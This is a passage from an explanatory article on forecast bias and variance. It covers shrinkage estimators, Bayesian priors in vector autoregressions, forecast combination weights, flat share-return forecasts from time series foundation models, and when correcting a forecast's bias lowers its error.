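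On average, the simple forecast is 9.3 too high in January and 6.7 too low in June. These biases cancel over a full year, so checking the mean error would not reveal them. In the published version, *Sometimes It's Better to Be Simple than Correct* (2016), Kolassa also applies the argument to influences other than seasonality. His talk lists typical weak signals in retail, such as day-of-week patterns in slow-moving products and the effect of weather on one product in one store.

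The result depends heavily on the length of the history, the noise and the size of the seasonal effects. With n years of history, the variance of the estimated strength is 2.5/n, so the correct model has the lower MSE when there are at least three years of data. It would also have the lower MSE with one year of data if the noise had a standard deviation below 19. If the seasonal effects were five times as large, ignoring them would give an MSE of about 1,720, against 1,050 for the correct model. Kolassa opens with a real series whose seasonal pattern is too strong to leave out, the well-known monthly counts of airline passengers.

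### Do forecasters worry too much about bias?

Katsikopoulos and Syntetos (2016), in *Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Demand Forecasting*, argue that supply-chain forecasters try hard to avoid bias, because it leads to too much or too little stock, but neglect the variance of their forecasts in the process. Both bias and variance contribute to the MSE, which companies often use to set safety stocks. Simple methods tend to have more bias and less variance, so a company that rejects them for their bias may end up with larger errors.

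In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) make the same complaint about many fields. "Bias bias" is their term for preferring models that are likely to have low bias while paying little attention to variance. The symptoms they list include judging models by how well they fit past data and looking for unbiased models without checking whether biased ones predict better.

One of their examples is Wübben and Wangenheim's study of how to predict which customers will buy again. An elaborate statistical model, fitted to 40 weeks of purchases, correctly classified 75% of a clothing retailer's customers, 74% of an airline's and 77% of a music seller's. A rule that counts customers as inactive after a certain number of months without a purchase got 83%, 77% and 77%. In another example, DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 methods of optimising a portfolio, each using ten years of past returns,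 with dividing the money equally. None of the 14 consistently earned better returns.

These comparisons do not isolate variance as the cause. Experienced managers chose the cut-off for inactive customers, so the simple rule used knowledge that the statistical model didn't have. The five-year half-life for exchange rates also drew on such knowledge. In both cases the forecaster fixed the parameter at a good guess, and whether (k − β)² < v holds depends on how close the guess k is to β as well as on the variance v that comes from estimating.

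Brighton and Gigerenzer do measure bias and variance separately in a different problem, judging which of two objects scores higher. A heuristic called take-the-best checks clues in order of past reliability and uses the first one that distinguishes the two. A "greedy" version recalculates each clue's reliability after allowing for the earlier ones. The greedy version has the same number of parameters and fit past data better, but it was worse at predicting which of two German cities was larger. In one artificial environment, take-the-best predicted better because it had less variance. In another, take-the-best was unbiased given enough data but predicted worse because it had more variance. A shorter calculation therefore doesn't guarantee low variance, and counting parameters can't show which method has less.

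It is harder to establish whether forecasters in general focus too much on bias, because the evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, contestants in an insurance prediction contest abandoned simple models for ones that fitted better. Brighton and Gigerenzer recommend comparing models that differ widely in complexity, and don't claim that simple models usually predict better. They also point out that averaging several models can reduce variance by adding complexity.

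### When the fuller model wins

The random walk does well for exchange rates because they are so persistent. It does badly for series that return quickly to their average, and its low mean error is then misleading. Lunsford and West simulated 1,000 samples from a second-order autoregression in which successive values have a correlation of about 0.45. One step ahead, the random walk's mean error was typically a fifth as large as that of a forecaster who knew the true parameters. But its root MSE was not lower than the estimated autoregression's in any of the 1,000 samples. They found the same conflict in four US series, including inflation and growth in output per person. The random walk had the smaller mean error in 84% of comparisons but did worse on squared error for all four series.

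Lunsford and West (2024) later examined the whole forecast distribution of ten macroeconomic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. A first-order autoregression gave reasonably well-calibrated distributions for the variables that seemed stationary, and a random walk did so for the others.

A forecaster can also make a model too simple. Brighton and Gigerenzer fitted curves of increasing complexity to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using 50 randomly chosen days. The error in predicting the other days fell and then rose as they added terms. In a simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the regression with exactly the ten predictors that mattered had a lower error on new data than any shorter or longer regression.

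Forecasting competitions give mixed support for choosing simpler models. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a broad review of the field, describes exponential smoothing and other simple methods as robust and less prone to overfitting. But it also reports that the best entries in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, combined forecasts from several methods. The winning entry in the 2020 M5 competition, which used daily sales from Walmart stores, averaged machine learning models, each trained on many products.

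A complicated model can forecast short, noisy series more accurately than a simpler one when it doesn't estimate everything from the series it is forecasting. If a thousand products share a seasonal pattern as weak as the one in Kolassa's simulation, using one year of data on all of them reduces the variance of the pattern's estimated strength from 2.5 to 0.0025. Time series foundation models take this further, since their developers fix the parameters in advance using other series. If the new series behaves differently from the others, however, the borrowed pattern biases the forecast.

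The better accuracy of a simple model is also no evidence that the effect it omits is absent. The seasonal pattern in Kolassa's series is real, and a shop that is right to ignore it with one year of data should test for it again with three.

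## Shrinking and averaging forecasts

A forecaster can shrink an estimate partway toward a fixed value instead of using it unchanged or replacing it with that value. In the advertising example, each advert adds 2 units to sales, and after 25 weeks the estimate of this effect has a variance of 4. Using the full estimate gives the same MSE as ignoring the adverts, but using half the estimate gives a lower MSE than either.

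### The best shrinkage factor

Suppose b is an unbiased estimate of θ with variance v, and the forecaster multiplies it by a factor c between 0 and 1. The result has a variance of c²v and a bias of −(1 − c)θ, so its MSE is

c²v + (1 − c)²θ².

Differentiating with respect to c and setting the result to zero gives cv = (1 − c)θ², and so

c = θ²/(θ² + v).

For the adverts, θ = 2 and v = 4, so c = 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Halving the estimate reduces its variance from 4 to 1 and introduces a bias of −1, so its MSE falls from 4 to 2. The weekly number of adverts has a variance of 16, so the error the estimate adds to the sales forecast falls from 64 to 32.

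The best c is below 1 whenever the estimate has variance, so a little shrinkage always lowers the MSE. But it is easy to shrink too much. If θ were 6, the best factor would be 0.9, and halving the estimate would raise its MSE from 4 to 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 36 = 10.

The formula contains θ, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate. But the average of b² is θ² + v, so the best factor can be written without θ, as 1 − v/E[b²]. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) treats this as a key advantage of the approach and traces a one-parameter version back to 1953. However, a forecaster with a single estimate has only one value of b² to use in place of the average. For the adverts, an estimate of 4 gives a factor of 0.75 and an estimate of 2 gives zero. Estimates between −2 and 2, which occur almost half the time, give a negative factor.

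### James–Stein estimation and ridge regression

With many estimates, the average of their squares is much more reliable. For n independent, normally distributed estimates with the same known variance v, the James–Stein estimator multiplies each one by

1 − (n − 2)v / (sum of the squared estimates).

James and Stein showed in 1961 that shrinking three or more estimates by a factor that depends on their sum of squares lowers the total expected squared error whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. According to *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012), the result holds however far the truth is from the value the estimates shrink towards, because the factor adapts. When the estimates are far from zero, their sum of squares is large and the factor is close to 1, so they barely change. A fixed factor of 0.5 can increase the error in that case. The gain is largest when the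 target is close to the truth, and setting negative factors to zero improves the estimator further.

If ten true values all equal 2 and v = 4, the James–Stein estimates have an average MSE of about 2.5, compared with 4 without shrinkage and 2 with the ideal factor. With three such values, their average MSE is about 3.5.

The guarantee applies only to the total error, so an individual estimate can get worse. Suppose nine of the ten true values are 0 and the tenth is 6.3. The total expected squared error falls from 40 to about 25, as before. But the MSE of the tenth estimate rises from 4 to about 11.5, while the MSE of each of the others falls to about 1.5. A company that uses James–Stein on ten products will therefore forecast an exceptional product less accurately, and that may be the product it cares about most.

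The guarantee can also fail in regression when the predictors behave differently in the forecast period than in the sample. *Shrinkage estimators for prediction out-of-sample* (2012) gives an example in which James–Stein beats the unshrunken estimates for most samples of predictors, but not all.

Ridge regression builds the shrinkage into the fitting. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared residuals + λ × (sum of squared coefficients).

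With one predictor, ridge regression multiplies the least squares coefficient by Q/(Q + λ), where Q is the sum of the predictor's squared deviations from its mean. The best penalty is λ = σ²/θ². In the advertising example, Q = 25 × 16 = 400 and λ = 1,600/4 = 400, which again gives a factor of 0.5. Since θ is unknown, forecasters usually try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts data they held back. With a time series, the held-back data should come after the data used for fitting. With several predictors, ridge regression most strongly shrinks the combinations of coefficients about which the sample contains the least information.

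### Priors in macroeconomic forecasting

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², the mean of θ given the data is

b × τ²/(τ² + v).

This is the best shrinkage factor with the unknown θ² replaced by τ², its average under the prior. Ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² gives the same answer. The James–Stein estimator approximates this factor by estimating τ² from the data, which is why *Kernel Mean Estimation and Stein's Effect* (2013) describes the estimator as an empirical Bayes method.

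Priors became popular in economics because of vector autoregressions, which forecast several series from the recent values of all of them. A model with seven variables and four lags has 29 coefficients in each equation, including the intercept. Under the large-sample rule, estimating them from 100 quarters of data adds about 29% of the noise variance to the one-step MSE. Ray Fair found in 1979 that the forecast errors of vector autoregressions without a prior could be about four times as large as those of a rival method.

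The standard remedy is the Minnesota prior. For series that wander, it centres the coefficient on each variable's own last value at 1 and all the others at 0, so each series starts as a random walk. For growth rates, economists usually centre all the coefficients at 0. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the original version also treats the error variances as known and the errors in different equations as uncorrelated, so the forecaster can estimate each equation separately. Each coefficient falls between its prior mean and its least squares estimate. If the prior has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and least squares gives 0.8 with the same variance, the result is 0.9 (ignoring the other coefficients).

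Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, reviewed five years of experience with such models and found them competitive with the large commercial models of the time, whose operators also adjusted the forecasts by hand. More recent evidence suggests that the prior matters most in big models. *Subspace Shrinkage in Conjugate Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (2021) tested models that pull the forecasts towards those of a factor model, which summarises many series by a few common movements. Without an informative prior on the coefficients as well, the small and medium-sized models forecast well, but some of the larger ones forecast badly. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) reports that newer, more elaborate priors don't seem to forecast better than good versions of the Minnesota prior.

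Least squares underestimates persistence in short samples, so pulling the coefficient towards 1 can reduce its bias as well as its variance. Part of the benefit may therefore come without a trade-off between the two. With 50 observations and a true persistence of 0.95, the least squares estimate averages about 0.87, and moving each estimate halfway to 1 raises the average to about 0.935.

### How a forecast can be biased and unbiased at once

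Like the shrunken forecasts for new products, a Bayesian forecast is biased when the parameters are held fixed. If the prior is right, however, it is unbiased given the forecast, meaning that outcomes average x across the cases where the forecast is x. Suppose θ varies from case to case with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the estimate b has a variance of 4 around θ. The forecaster reports b/2.

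For any fixed θ, the forecast averages θ/2 over many samples, so its bias is −θ/2.

We can instead hold the forecast fixed and average over all the cases in which it occurs. Across cases, θ and b have a covariance of 4, and b has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. If both are normal, the average θ given b is (4/8)b = b/2, which is the forecast. When the estimate is 6, for example, the forecaster reports 3, and θ averages 3. The unbiased estimate of 6 would be 3 too high on average.

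High estimates tend to come from samples in which chance pushed the estimate up, and shrinking offsets this error. Averaging over all samples for a single θ hides the error, because the average also includes samples in which chance pushed the estimate down.

This only works if the prior describes the cases the forecaster meets. The table shows what happens when it doesn't. In every row, b and the true values each have a variance of 4. The true values have a mean of 0, except in the row with the wrong mean.

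| Forecaster's prior | Factor | Average θ after a forecast of 3 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (mean 0, variance 4) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| Too narrow (variance 1) | 0.2 | 7.5 | 2.72 |
| Too wide (variance 36) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.28 |
| Wrong mean (0 when the true mean is 3) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 4.00 |

A prior that is too narrow shrinks the forecasts too much, and a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression over many cases would have a slope of 2.5. A prior that is too wide gives a slope of 0.56. Both still give more accurate forecasts than no shrinkage, even with the assumed variance wrong by a factor of 4 or 9. Shrinking towards the wrong value is more dangerous, because it makes every forecast 1.5 too low on average and raises the MSE above that of the raw estimate. A forecaster with hundreds of similar products can detect these faults and adjust the prior, but someone with a single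 short series mostly has to rely on judgement.

### Averaging unbiased forecasts

Forecasters can also reduce variance by combining several forecasts. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and eᵢ is the error of forecast i, the error of the combination is

(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) + (w₁ + w₂ + … − 1)Y.

When the weights sum to one, the last term disappears. The mean error is then a weighted average of the individual mean errors, so combining unbiased forecasts gives an unbiased one. If the weights instead sum to 0.9 and the outcome averages 100, combining unbiased forecasts gives one that is 10 too low on average. This assumes the weights are fixed. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights estimated from data can be correlated with the forecasts, which can introduce a bias even when the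 weights sum to one.

Even when each forecast is unbiased given its own value, their average can be biased given its value. Suppose monthly sales equal 100 + A + B + noise, where A depends on advance orders, B depends on the weather, and A, B and the noise are independent with mean 0. One analyst sees only the orders and forecasts 100 + A. Another sees only the weather and forecasts 100 + B. Each forecast is unbiased given its own value. Their average is 100 + (A + B)/2, which moves only half as far from 100 as it should, so when the average forecast is 101, sales average 102.

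The average still has a lower MSE than either analyst's forecast alone, 6 instead of 8. But the best combination gives each forecast a weight of 1 and uses an intercept of −100. This recovers 100 + A + B and lowers the MSE to 4.

A regression can find such weights. In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed regressing past outcomes on the competing forecasts, with an intercept and no restriction on the weights. The intercept makes the combined forecast's errors average zero over the estimation sample, even if the original forecasts were biased. However, the forecaster has to estimate more coefficients.

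### Why equal weights often win

In practice, a simple average of forecasts is often more accurate than a more sophisticated weighted average. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, when they found that the best combinations often used weights that adapted little or not at all to the data.

Estimation error explains much of it. Say two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 4 and 5, and the covariance of their errors is 2. With weights of w and 1 − w, the MSE is

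4w² + 5(1 − w)² + 4w(1 − w) = 3.2 + 5(w − 0.6)².

The best weight w on the first forecast is 0.6, which gives an MSE of 3.2. Equal weights give 3.25, so using the best weights would reduce the MSE by only 1.5%. If the forecaster estimates w from T past errors that are independent over time, the estimate has a variance of about 3.2/(5T), which adds 3.2/T to the MSE. With 20 observations the total is 3.36, worse than the simple average. The estimated weights match the simple average at T = 64, or 16 years of quarterly forecasts.

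The earlier rule for fixing a coefficient also applies to a weight. Fixing w at 0.5 gives a lower MSE than estimating it when (0.5 − 0.6)² is less than the variance of the estimated weight. Each additional forecast adds another weight to estimate. With ten forecasts and 40 quarters of data, estimating nine free weights adds roughly 9/40, or 22%, to the MSE.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes several studies that support this explanation. One of them, by Elliott, shows that the possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. But *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Changes in the economy can also make old weights misleading, and more data from before the change won't help.

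The evidence for the puzzle is also less decisive than it seems. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy can hardly distinguish estimated weights from equal ones when both combine the same models, because variability in the models obscures the difference. A test that finds no significant gain from estimated weights is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

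A compromise is to shrink the estimated weights towards equality. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) does this with a shrinkage factor chosen from the data. In the example with T = 64, the best weight differs from 0.5 by 0.1, and its estimate has a variance of 0.01, so the best factor is 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.01) = 0.5. Moving the estimated weight halfway to 0.5 gives an MSE of 3.225, compared with 3.25 for either equal or fully estimated weights.

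### Restricting the weights

Restricting the weights has a similar effect to shrinkage. Zou and colleagues compared the main restrictions, including the three regressions that Granger and Ramanathan considered. Of these three, the regression with an intercept and free weights always fits past data at least as well as the one with free weights and no intercept, which fits at least as well as the one whose weights must sum to one. The variance of the combined forecast is highest for the first and lowest for the last. If the best combination needs an intercept, only the regression that includes one is unbiased given the forecasts being combined.

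Weights that sum to one can still be extreme, such as 50 and −49. This can happen when two forecasts are very similar, because past data then contain little information about how to divide the weight between them. Requiring the weights to be non-negative as well keeps each one between 0 and 1. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes this restriction as accepting a small bias for a large reduction in variance.

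In simulations by Zou and colleagues, free weights usually gave the lower MSE. Non-negative weights that summed to one did better in the harder cases, where the predictors sometimes took extreme values and the candidate models shared predictors. The simulations were favourable to free weights because they used 10,000 observations to weight 10 or 11 forecasts, so estimating the weights added almost no error. In the simplest design, the models also used separate, independent predictors, like the two analysts, one of whom saw only orders and the other only the weather. The best weights were therefore all close to 1, and forcing them to be non-negative and sum to one made the squared residuals six times as large.

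The forecasts people combine in practice usually share most of their information, and their track records are much shorter. Both facts favour restricted weights. Zou and colleagues suggest choosing among the restrictions by testing which gives the narrowest prediction intervals. But their procedure randomly assigns periods to fitting and testing, so with a time series it would partly use the future to predict the past.

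### Nearly flat forecasts of share returns

In August 2026, Wan and colleagues reported nearly flat forecasts of share returns, an extreme case of shrinkage. They call it "forecast collapse" when forecasts are both nearly flat and poor at ranking, and they trace the two problems to different causes.

To see how flat a good forecast should be, measure the forecast and the outcome as deviations from their means and multiply the forecast by the factor s that minimises squared error. As in any least squares regression, s = Cov(F, Y)/Var(F). The standard deviation of sF, divided by that of Y, is then

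|Cov(F, Y)| / [sd(F) sd(Y)] = |corr(F, Y)|.

The standard deviation of a correctly scaled forecast equals the outcome's standard deviation times the correlation between forecast and outcome. Forecasts should therefore vary less when the outcome is less predictable.

Wan and colleagues ran two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos, on 97 public benchmark tasks. As expected, the forecasts varied less relative to the outcomes on tasks that were harder to predict. Where simple fitted models explained at least 30% of the variance, the forecasts varied about three quarters as much as the outcomes. Where the simple models explained less than 5%, the forecasts varied less than 6% as much as the outcomes.

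Forecasts for the hours in which a share rose by 2% will turn out to have been far too low, but this is not bias, because nobody could have picked out those hours in advance. Forecasts that varied as much as actual returns would look more realistic but would be biased, because high forecasts would be too high on average and low forecasts too low.

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compare two models on a series that jumps at random between 0 and 1. TimesFM, trained on squared error, forecasts close to 0.5. Chronos, trained to predict a whole distribution, tends to choose 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues call TimesFM's tendency a "regression-to-the-mean bias", but if 0 and 1 are equally likely, 0.5 is the unbiased forecast. Its MSE is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing 0 or 1. Forecasting 0 or 1 is useful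 mainly to someone who wants a plausible path, as in the study of chaotic systems, where averaging possible paths destroys their shape.

A forecast can still vary less than it should. Wan and colleagues trained a small neural network on squared error to predict the next hour's return for 1,000 US shares. The forecasts varied only 2.7% as much as the returns, and their correlation with returns across shares averaged 0.046. Dividing 0.046 by 0.027 suggests that the forecasts should have varied about 1.7 times as much. This is a bias given the forecast, with a Mincer–Zarnowitz slope above 1. When the same kind of network predicted changes in trading volume, which are easier to forecast, the forecasts varied 39% as much as the outcomes and had a correlation of 0.53 with them.

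### When the user needs a ranking

An investor choosing which shares to buy needs to know which will do better, not the exact return on each. Flattening the forecasts by multiplying them all by the same positive number does no harm here, because their order stays the same. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error also ranks the shares as well as the available information allows.

A model can rank shares much less well than it could and still lose very little on squared error. When Wan and colleagues retrained the network to maximise the correlation across shares, the correlation rose from 0.046 to 0.124, so the data already contained the information needed for a better ranking. But a correctly scaled forecast with a correlation of r reduces the MSE by a fraction r², which is only about 1.5% for 0.124 and 0.2% for 0.046. Training on squared error therefore does little to move the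 model towards the better ranking.

Errors measured one share at a time can also stay the same while the forecasts get worse at ranking the shares. In a two-share example, Wan and colleagues kept each forecast's relationship with its own outcome the same and changed only its relationship with the other share's outcome. The squared error stayed at 1.40, but the chance of putting the two shares in the right order fell from 69% to 52%.

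Correlation ignores scale, so training on it alone produced forecasts that varied 25 times as much as the returns. Their MSE was about 1,000 times as large as under squared error. Wan and colleagues combined correlation and squared error in a method called Calibrank. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.126 and varied 1.8 times as much as the returns. Across twelve other network designs, Calibrank raised the average correlation from 0.062 to 0.123 and the average MSE by about a third.

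Wan and colleagues present this as a trade-off between ranking and calibration and aim for forecasts that vary about as much as the returns. But by their own formula, a correlation of 0.126 means the forecasts should vary only about 13% as much, so Calibrank's forecasts were roughly 15 times too spread out. The user can fix this after training by estimating one multiplier on past data and using it to shrink each hour's forecasts towards their average, which lowers the squared error without changing the ranking. Most of the apparent trade-off would then disappear, although the multiplier would be hard to estimate for such noisy returns.

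The better ranking improved the risk-adjusted return of a simple investment rule that bought shares with above-average forecasts and sold the others short. Average return divided by its standard deviation rose from 0.052 with squared-error training to 0.170 with a version of Calibrank. This calculation leaves out trading costs, which matter a great deal for hourly trades, and the ranking results come from a single set of US shares.

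## Deciding whether to correct a bias

A forecaster whose past forecasts were too high by an average of 15 can subtract 15 from every new forecast. But the 15 is only an estimate of the bias, and any error in it goes into all the corrected forecasts. The bias may also have changed by the time the forecaster applies the correction.

### When subtracting the mean error helps

Let b be the true bias, s the standard deviation of the errors around it and n the number of past errors, and suppose the errors are independent. An uncorrected forecast has an MSE of s² + b². The mean of the past errors has an expected value of b and a variance of s²/n. Subtracting it removes the bias but adds this variance, so the corrected forecast has an MSE of s² + s²/n. The correction therefore lowers the expected MSE only if

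|b| > s/√n.

When a bias is estimated from 24 past errors, correcting it lowers the mean squared error (MSE) only if the true bias exceeds 0.20 standard deviations of the errors. For a shop whose monthly sales forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 50 units, the threshold is 10.2 units. Correcting a true bias of 20 units lowers the MSE from 2,900 to 2,604, but correcting a true bias of 5 units raises it from 2,525 to 2,604.

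A needless correction is cheap as long as the bias stays the same. With 24 errors it adds at most s²/24, about 4% of the noise variance, while the possible gain grows with the square of the bias. The greater danger is that the bias changes. Over any set of forecasts, subtracting a constant c changes the MSE by

c² − 2c × (mean error over those forecasts).

Subtracting a positive correction from new forecasts lowers their MSE only if their mean error is more than half the correction. For example, the Bank of England's four-quarter inflation forecasts had a mean error of +0.54 for 2014 to 2018 and −1.36 for 2019 to 2023. Subtracting 0.54 from the later forecasts would have changed their mean error to −1.90 and raised their MSE by 1.76.

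### Overlapping errors

Overlapping errors raise the threshold because they make the mean error less reliable. In the earlier example of a random walk forecast four quarters ahead, the standard error roughly doubles, so with 24 quarterly errors the bias has to exceed about 0.40 standard deviations instead of 0.20.

Some autocorrelation doesn't raise the threshold, because it also makes past errors informative about the next one. Let cⱼ be the covariance of errors j periods apart. For forecasts h steps ahead and a long record, correcting helps if

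b² > (1/n)[c₀ + 2(c₁ + … + cₕ₋₁)].

Only error covariances at lags shorter than the forecast horizon affect the threshold. One-step forecasts have no such lags, so their threshold is still s/√n, however strongly the errors are correlated. But when one-step errors are correlated, a forecaster can usually do better than subtracting their long-run mean. If successive errors average zero and have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting half of the latest error from the next forecast cuts the MSE by 25%.

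### Why a significance test gives a different answer

A test at the 5% level requires a mean error of about two standard errors, because it is designed to avoid declaring a bias that isn't there. But correcting a bias lowers the expected MSE if the true bias exceeds just one standard error. If the shop's true bias is 15 units, correcting it lowers the expected MSE by 4%, but the test would detect the bias only about 31% of the time. With 10,000 forecasts, by contrast, a bias of 0.03 standard deviations is usually significant, yet removing it lowers the MSE by less than 0.1%.

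The forecaster can also subtract part of the mean error. By the earlier shrinkage formula, the best fraction to subtract is b²/(b² + s²/n). The forecaster can estimate this fraction as 1 − 1/t², where t is the mean error divided by its standard error, or as zero if t is between −1 and 1. The shop's mean error of +15 gives t = 1.47 and a fraction of 0.54, so the shop would subtract 8 units.

This fraction is also noisy. If the mean error is normally distributed and there is no bias, the partial correction adds only a third as much to the MSE as a full correction. If the true bias is between two and three standard errors, the partial correction leaves up to about 1.5 times as much added error as the full one.

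### Recalibrating volatility forecasts

The Mincer–Zarnowitz line can correct both the level and the spread of the forecasts, but it requires estimating two coefficients. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, tested it on forecasts of realised volatility, which is how much an asset's price varies over a day, measured from prices five minutes apart. The study compares nine foundation models with eight econometric models on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, at horizons of one, five and 22 trading days.

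Brini's main loss function is QLIKE. For a variance forecast F and an actual variance V, the loss is

V/F − log(V/F) − 1.

The conditional mean of the variance minimises the expected QLIKE loss. Forecasting half the actual variance gives a loss of 0.31 and forecasting double gives 0.19, so QLIKE penalises low forecasts more.

After a year of forecasts, Brini regressed actual volatility on each model's past forecasts every day for each asset, and used the fitted line to adjust the new forecast. Each regression used only forecasts whose outcomes were already known. The table shows average losses for five of the 17 models. Log-HAR is an econometric model that regresses the logarithm of volatility on its averages over the past day, week and month. Tiny Time Mixers is the smallest of the foundation models.

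| Forecast | Log-HAR | Tiny Time Mixers | TimesFM 2.5 | Chronos-Bolt (base) | Moirai 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, original | 0.196 | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.209 | 0.204 |
| 1 day, corrected | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 5 days, original | 0.298 | 0.293 | 0.317 | 0.325 | 0.335 |
| 5 days, corrected | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| 22 days, original | 0.545 | 0.535 | 0.634 | 0.650 | 0.697 |
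| 22 days, corrected | 0.798 | 0.750 | 0.816 | 0.769 | 0.784 |

One day ahead, the correction improved the forecasts of eight of the 17 models, worsened those of eight and left one unchanged. Five days ahead, it improved six and worsened eleven. At 22 days, it raised the loss of all 17 by 12% to 81%.

Brini attributes the losses at longer horizons to overlapping forecasts, which make the coefficients so uncertain that estimating them adds more error than correcting the bias removes. The first year of daily forecasts contains only about eleven separate 22-day periods. The timing probably made the losses worse, because for the shares that first year was 2019, a calm one, and the corrections estimated from it were then applied during the market turmoil of March 2020. The regression also estimates mean volatility, while expected QLIKE is lowest when the variance forecast equals the mean variance,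 which is higher than the square of mean volatility.

Tests for bias were a poor guide to which forecasts needed correcting. For forecasts 22 days ahead, the joint Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected the hypothesis that Log-HAR was unbiased for 84% of the assets, yet the correction raised its loss by 46%. For forecasts one day ahead, the test rejected the same hypothesis about Tiny Time Mixers for 88% of the assets, and the correction raised its loss by 3%.

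Brini also tried a simpler correction, which multiplies each variance forecast by the average ratio of actual to forecast variance over the last 250 forecasts with known outcomes. This lowered Log-HAR's loss by 2.4% one day ahead and 1.2% five days ahead, but raised it by 12.5% at 22 days. Estimating one number instead of two probably helped, although this correction also used a shorter, more recent record.

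Elaborate corrections can work when there is enough data. *ECHO* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) corrected the forecasts of five foundation models on nine datasets, including electricity use, traffic, weather and exchange rates. The method combines two corrections. One moves the forecast partway towards what followed similar stretches of the past. The other predicts the model's error from its past errors, using ridge regression to shrink the coefficients. ECHO weights the two by their past accuracy.

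At a horizon of 64 steps, ECHO lowered the MSE in all 45 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 9.26%. The gains ranged from almost nothing for Sundial on one electricity dataset (0.337 to 0.336) to about a third for Chronos-Bolt on traffic (0.289 to 0.190). Both parts of ECHO limit how far they move the forecast, which reduces the error added by estimating the correction. But the gains don't measure the effect of correcting bias alone, because ECHO in effect combines the original forecast with a second one drawn from similar past stretches.

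### Converting forecasts from logarithms

Forecasters often model the logarithm of a series and then convert the forecast back. If the logarithm of the outcome is normal with mean m and variance v, then exp(m) is the median of the outcome. The mean is

exp(m + v/2),

so multiplying the converted forecast by exp(v/2) removes its bias. In the earlier lognormal example, the correction is 13%. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.1, the correction is only 0.5%, and even with known parameters it lowers the root MSE by just 0.1%.

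Estimation error can easily outweigh gains this small. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, simulated three related series 10,000 times, estimating the model from 100 observations each time. They chose the number of lags and the long-run relationships from the data, as a forecaster would. For the series that returned quickly to its mean, the correction did not improve accuracy at any horizon up to 16 steps. For the two that wandered, the uncorrected forecast was generally more accurate, increasingly so at longer horizons. The correction helped somewhat only for the random walk at short horizons.

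Bårdsen and Lütkepohl found much the same with quarterly US investment and gross national product from 1947 to 1988. The corrected and uncorrected forecasts were about equally accurate at short horizons, and the uncorrected forecast was generally better at longer ones. Earlier work on these data had reported large gains from the correction, but it averaged the errors at 29 horizons from a single starting date. Those errors overlap heavily, so they amount to little more than one trial. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl instead re-estimated the model each quarter and compared the forecasts separately at each horizon.

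Part of the problem is that the forecaster has to estimate v. In a random walk whose shocks have a variance of 0.01, the right multiplier for a forecast 16 steps ahead is exp(0.08) = 1.083. Estimating the persistence as 1.05 instead of 1 raises the multiplier to 1.20, and estimating it as 0.95 lowers the multiplier to 1.04.

Estimation error also pushes the uncorrected forecast up, which can make the correction excessive even when v is known. Suppose the estimate of m is normal and unbiased, with variance w. Its exponential then averages exp(m + w/2), which is already above the median. The multiplier that minimises the expected squared error is

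exp(v/2 + w/2)/exp(2w) = exp(v/2 − 3w/2).

If w is more than a third of v, the best multiplier is below 1, so the forecaster should lower the forecast instead of raising it. When both variances are small, the full correction beats no correction only if w is less than about a sixth of v. For a random walk with an estimated trend, w/v equals h/T, where h is the number of steps ahead and T is the number of observations. With 100 observations, this ratio passes one sixth at 17 steps, even if the forecaster estimates no other coefficients.

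Brini's results are similar. When Log-HAR used the log-normal formula for the mean of the variance, its loss fell by about 3% one day ahead and 2% five days ahead, but rose by about 4% at 22 days. These are estimates from the change in the ratio of Log-HAR's loss to that of the Tiny Time Mixers forecasts, which were unchanged.

### Correcting after a sudden shift

Forecasts often become biased because the series has moved to a new level that the model doesn't reflect. An intercept correction adjusts the model's constant for its latest errors. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, show that if the constant shifted once before the forecast, carrying the latest one-step error forward at every step removes the bias.

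Suppose monthly sales follow an autoregression with a persistence of 0.8 and shocks with a standard deviation of 8. The constant rises by 10, but the forecaster keeps using the old one. On average, a forecast three months ahead is too low by 10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 24.4. The latest one-step error (forecast minus actual) averages −10. Subtracting it from the forecast at each step adds an average of 24.4 by the third month, which removes the bias. Adjusting only the first step would add an average of 6.4 and leave the forecast 18 too low.

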